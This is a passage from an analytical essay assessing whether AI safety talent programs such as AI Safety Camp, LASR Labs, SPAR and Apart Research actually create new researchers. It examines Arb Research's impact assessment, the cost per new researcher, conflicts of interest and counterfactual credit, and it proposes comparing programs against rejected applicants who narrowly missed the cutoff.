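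The list therefore shows that the camp had never produced many papers, but it is no evidence that the camp had got worse. The organisers didn't claim to have produced many. Ellen wrote that they had never aimed at selective journals or conferences, and that some papers "came out anyway". Linsefors thought most of the camp's value came from people learning to do research, and pointed out that alumni had published a lot that wasn't on the list.

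Kwa still thought peer review was a useful check that work is new, clearly explained and meets some minimum standard, and said interpretability was becoming a field where this check works. That seems right, since a reviewer can ask an interpretability team for a missing control experiment but has little to offer a project that organises tech workers. Papers are also a fair test of LASR Labs, which exists to produce them.

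Kwa had a second objection, which was to counting researchers at all. If a few people produce most of the value, a funder should add up the research that alumni go on to do, not the number of alumni doing it. The grants that camp projects won later are similarly lopsided. AI Safety Camp lists about $1.4 million for 11 projects, and three of them received over 80% of it. (The modularity project came fourth.)

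Linsefors agreed that this mattered, but was unsure how well the most successful alumni would have done without the camp. Papers raise the same difficulty. When the camp's 2025 team found that linear probes can detect deception, Apollo Research was reaching a similar result, so the field might have lost little if the team had never met. Whether a funder counts papers or people, it needs to know the program's counterfactual effect, meaning what would not have happened without the program.

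### What Arb Research counted

The camp had paid for a study of this. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, by Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin, came out in January 2024. It starts from a simple model of a research field:

field's productivity = number of researchers × effort × productivity of each × how well they are matched to projects

Holton and Yagudin judged the camp by how many new researchers it creates, because effort, productivity and matching all have upper limits, while the number of researchers can keep growing. A short program is also unlikely to have a lasting effect on how hard or how well people work.

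This does not address Kwa's objection, because productivity in the model is an average. Suppose a field has 100 equally productive researchers and the camp adds one who is a tenth as productive. The number of researchers rises by 1%, but average productivity falls by about 0.9%, so the field's total output rises by only 0.1%. The assessment did not measure the quality of anyone's research, on the grounds that it was too hard to judge.

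Arb's first source was a survey answered by 24 people, about a tenth of everyone who had attended. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, although Arb gives the number as five later in its report. Eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. People with strong feelings about a program are more likely to answer a survey about it, so Arb also calculated the rate assuming the camp had changed nothing for anyone who didn't reply, which gives four people out of 249, or 1.6%.

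The second source avoids this problem. Arb looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions, all of which ran online, and checked what they had published. It found:

- 48 who had published something in AI or AI safety
- 21 who had published nothing in those fields before the camp but had done so since, leaving out the camp project and anything that followed from it
- 8 who also had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field, and whose careers the camp had therefore plausibly changed

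Eight out of 101 is 7.9%. Arb estimated with 70% confidence that 5–10% of participants in future camps would become researchers who otherwise wouldn't have.

One of the eight was Fabien Roger, then at Redwood Research, who later co-wrote the study showing that "unlearning" leaves most of the information in a model's weights. Arb considered Roger typical of the eight and Alex Mallen, then at EleutherAI, the most impactful.

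Almost half the participants had published in the field, and a program could truthfully advertise that. But only a sixth of the participants who had published are in the final count.

### What a new researcher costs

Arb assumed that a future camp would have about 100 participants and cost between $60,000 and $300,000 a year. The cost per new researcher is then

annual budget / (participants × share who become new researchers)

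With a $60,000 budget and a 10% rate, this comes to $6,000. With a $300,000 budget and a 5% rate, it comes to $60,000. Arb's headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 leaves out both extremes because it pairs the small budget with the low rate and the large budget with the high one. That pairing would make sense if a better-funded camp converted more people, but nobody has shown that it does.

The rate itself is also uncertain. With only eight cases among 101 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 15%.

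| Share who become new researchers | Cost each at $60,000 a year | Cost each at $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (survey, assuming no effect on non-respondents) | $37,500 | $187,500 |
| 4% (bottom of the interval) | $15,000 | $75,000 |
| 5% (Arb's low estimate) | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 10% (Arb's high estimate) | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 15% (top of the interval) | $4,000 | $20,000 |

The left-hand column is closer to the camp today, since its two organisers took $61,000 between them for the 2026 edition. Neither column includes the participants' time. At 140 hours each, 100 people put in 14,000 hours, or 1,400 to 2,800 hours for each new researcher at Arb's rates. The other participants presumably learned something too, so their time wasn't all wasted.

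Arb estimated from the Long-Term Future Fund's grants that an AI safety researcher costs about $80,000 a year to support. Finding a new researcher costs less than that in every case in the table except the most pessimistic. A funder who expects to support these people for several years should therefore worry less about whether they cost $6,000 or $60,000 each to find, and more about whether they are better than whoever else the money would have supported.

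Arb Research acknowledged that extra researchers don't help a field that lacks the money to pay them. A year later, AI Safety Camp wrote in its appeal that the field's bottlenecks had shifted to salaries and managing organisations.

Small changes in the assumptions also make a large difference. In a discussion below the assessment, Arb first estimated that $1 million spent on the camp would buy 333 years of research, assuming $30,000 per researcher and ten-year careers. The estimate fell to about 75 years when Arb discounted future research by 20% a year, as another model of such programs does, and assumed that only half the new people would become research scientists. It would halve if the new researchers also took three years to enter the field.

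### Who did the assessment, and what it missed

The main weakness is the lack of a comparison group. Arb cut its count from 21 people to eight, in effect guessing that the other 13 would have published without the camp. The guess could be wrong in either direction, because someone with no research experience may already have been determined to enter the field, while someone with a doctorate in machine learning may have moved into safety only because of the camp. Steiner, in *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, had the same trouble interpreting interviews with participants, who were already becoming more involved in AI safety when they applied.

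The method also misses some effects. Leaving out follow-up work makes sense if the aim is to find people with independent careers, but it could exclude someone like Bushnaq, whose later research grew out of the camp project. The method also doesn't count people who would have entered the field anyway but got there sooner because of the camp. Ariel Gil, whose camp project became an organisation called the AI Standards Lab, guessed that getting a full-time job in the field would have taken at least a year longer without the camp. At the going rate, a year of research is worth about $80,000, which is more than a cheap edition of the camp costs to run.

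Arb was also not very independent of the camp. The camp commissioned the work, and both of Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended it. They and the camp's organisers were invited to comment before publication. Leech appears in the report as a typical example of a researcher the camp produced. But Holton, who led the investigation, had no connection with the camp, according to Ellen.

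In the 2024 discussion, Habryka said that people very rarely make strongly negative public statements about someone who is paying them. Linsefors answered that the organisers had asked for an honest evaluation, hadn't tried to influence it, and were unlikely to hire Arb again. Habryka thought this helped only a little, because people still feel indebted and Arb would want other clients.

The report does include the unflattering 1.6% and the calculation behind every estimate, so readers can substitute their own assumptions. The conflict of interest matters most for the step from 21 to eight, which depended on someone's judgment of individual careers.

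Linsefors asked Arb to interview the camp's most successful alumni about how much it had mattered to them, and said a second report would contain the results. That report doesn't seem to have appeared in the nearly three years since. For its 11th edition, the camp relied on its own records, which showed 43 jobs in AI safety and ten new organisations. The camp counts only those it knows about, and doesn't estimate how many would exist without it.

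### Four of six people at Apollo

The best evidence that the camp has mattered to interpretability comes from Bushnaq, who said in early 2024 that about four of the six people on Apollo's interpretability team had been to a camp. Bushnaq also wrote, in a comment on the camp's earlier funding appeal, that the 2022 edition was "what got me into the field" and that no other formal program at the time could have replaced it.

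This is a strong case because Bushnaq can describe both the route and the lack of an alternative. It shows that someone can go from a part-time online project to a career in interpretability, but not how often that happens. Four of the six people on one team had been to the camp, but someone deciding whether to apply or donate needs to know what share of camp participants end up on such a team, which is far lower. Ellen counted six alumni at Apollo in all, out of 251 people who had attended the first eight editions, or about 2.4%.

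Even the four out of six may not show that the camp helped. Newcomers had few programs to choose from in 2021 and 2022, so a person keen enough to join Apollo would quite likely have tried the camp first.

Credit is even harder to assign when people attend several programs. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded and runs Apollo, is also a camp alumnus, and the camp includes both of Apollo's founders in its list of careers. But when Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) asked him what had mattered most, he answered that "Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". In his answer, which Bergal published in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), he also credits personal grants and several people, but doesn't mention the camp.

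Both programs could still be right to claim Apollo. If Hobbhahn needed the camp to get started and MATS to find co-founders, Apollo would not exist without both, so each can claim the whole company. If either program would have been enough, removing one would have changed nothing, so neither can claim Apollo, even though Hobbhahn needed one of them. Adding up every program's counterfactual effect can therefore count the same career twice or not at all.

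Bergal also describes a 2023 survey that asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or were likely to, to name the four biggest influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, and 2% named MATS. The published list goes down to influences that five people named, and the camp isn't on it. That is weak evidence about the camp's influence, since the respondents were not a random sample and the camp had few alumni.

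### Ninety per cent of LASR alumni

LASR Labs wrote in its advertisement for the summer 2026 round that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. It named the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo, OpenAI and Coefficient Giving among their employers. It didn't say how many alumni it had traced, how long after the program it had checked, or what counted as working in the field.

Even if the 90% figure is exactly right, it doesn't show how many people LASR moved into the field, because LASR selects people who already want such jobs. If 80% of them would have found such work anyway, the program moved one person in ten into the field. If 40% would have, it moved half of them. Arb's count of 48 people who had published something had the same limitation before anyone asked which of them the camp had influenced.

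The figure is still useful to newcomers deciding whether to give up three months for the program, because it suggests that LASR alumni rarely leave the field or fail to find work in it.

Kairos, which runs SPAR, reported in 2026 that it had found about 80 people working full-time at core AI safety organisations after taking part in its programs. An AI agent looked up past participants' careers, and staff then checked each match by hand. Kairos called the count conservative. It thought a large fraction of these careers were mainly due to its work, partly because many of the people had attended no other program.

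But Kairos also supports university groups and runs workshops, and it doesn't say how many of the 80 came through SPAR. Even if all of them did, they would be a small share of SPAR's alumni, since 309 people took part in fall 2025 alone. Many of those are probably still students, so a low rate now wouldn't mean SPAR had failed.

Apart Research's evidence is thinner. Around the end of 2023, when ten of its 24 fellows had finished their research, it reported that two fellows were on track for research positions at Oxford. It also reported that hackathon participants felt 9.15 percentage points more inclined to work on AI safety afterwards, but a weekend with enthusiastic people could easily produce a change like that, and it could easily fade. In a later appeal, Apart claimed "significant counterfactual impact" and supported the claim with the example of a serial entrepreneur from one of its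 2024 hackathons. It also says that alumni have moved into safety jobs, but not what proportion of them did.

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 AI safety talent programs, including these four, for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). None had published a comparison of participants with people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate of the survey behind their claims. AI Safety Camp was the only one that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The public therefore knows most about the camp, probably because it had the least money. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, suggested that the camp commissioned and published the assessment because its fundraising was going badly, while better-funded programs had less reason to.

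### Following the people who just missed

Thomas-Walters proposes using rejected applicants as a comparison group. Suppose a program scores applications out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 70. Applicants who scored 71 and 69 are probably very similar, but only those who scored 71 got in. If 50% of those just above the line are working in AI safety a year and a half later, and 30% of those just below it are, the program probably caused most of the difference. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Researchers have used it to study early-career grants and a start-up accelerator.

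Programs already have the scores, and many careers are visible on LinkedIn or in lists of published papers, so the study wouldn't need a survey. The programs would need past applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the data. They should also define success in advance and have someone who doesn't know which applicants got in judge who met that definition.

The difficulty is getting a large enough sample. A simple comparison needs about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50%, and about 350 for a rise from 30% to 40%. LASR takes 12 to 16 people a round. If six of them were close to the admission cutoff, it would need 15 rounds to reach 90, so several programs would have to pool their data.

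The design suits some of the four programs better than others. LASR judges all applicants by one standard, so its near-misses are easy to identify. At SPAR and AI Safety Camp, the comparison should be with people who narrowly missed every project they applied to, and the camp's leads would need to keep their rankings. Apart has many near-misses, and its hackathon judges' standards drift, which would help a study because luck then partly decides who gets through.

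A lottery would be better still. A SPAR mentor with one place left and two applicants they like equally could toss a coin. Kidd objected to randomising MATS's admissions because its mentors are volunteers who want the best people available, and because results could take 6 to 18 months when the field may have only a few years. Those are good reasons not to randomise a whole cohort, but they apply only weakly to the last place on a team.

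Rejected applicants will often join another program, so the study would measure how much better one program is than the alternatives. A donor choosing between programs needs that comparison, but it wouldn't show what would happen if all the programs closed.

It would also not directly measure a program's effect on the strongest applicants, who are never near the admission cutoff. A commenter from ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses, said its program of about 15 people exists mainly for the best three. When another commenter raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to find a job in the field without help. That may be right, but a program could still change what these people do in their jobs. Hobbhahn, for example, would probably have worked in AI safety without MATS, but says Apollo would not exist without it.

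The study could try to answer Kwa by comparing the value of the research each group went on to do, but heavy tails would make the result close to meaningless. Suppose that three people out of 200 produce most of the value, and that the program has no effect on them. There is a one in four chance that all three fall on the same side of the line, which would make the program look either wonderful or harmful. Counting people in research jobs is a cruder measure, but a study of a few hundred applicants could get a reliable answer from it.
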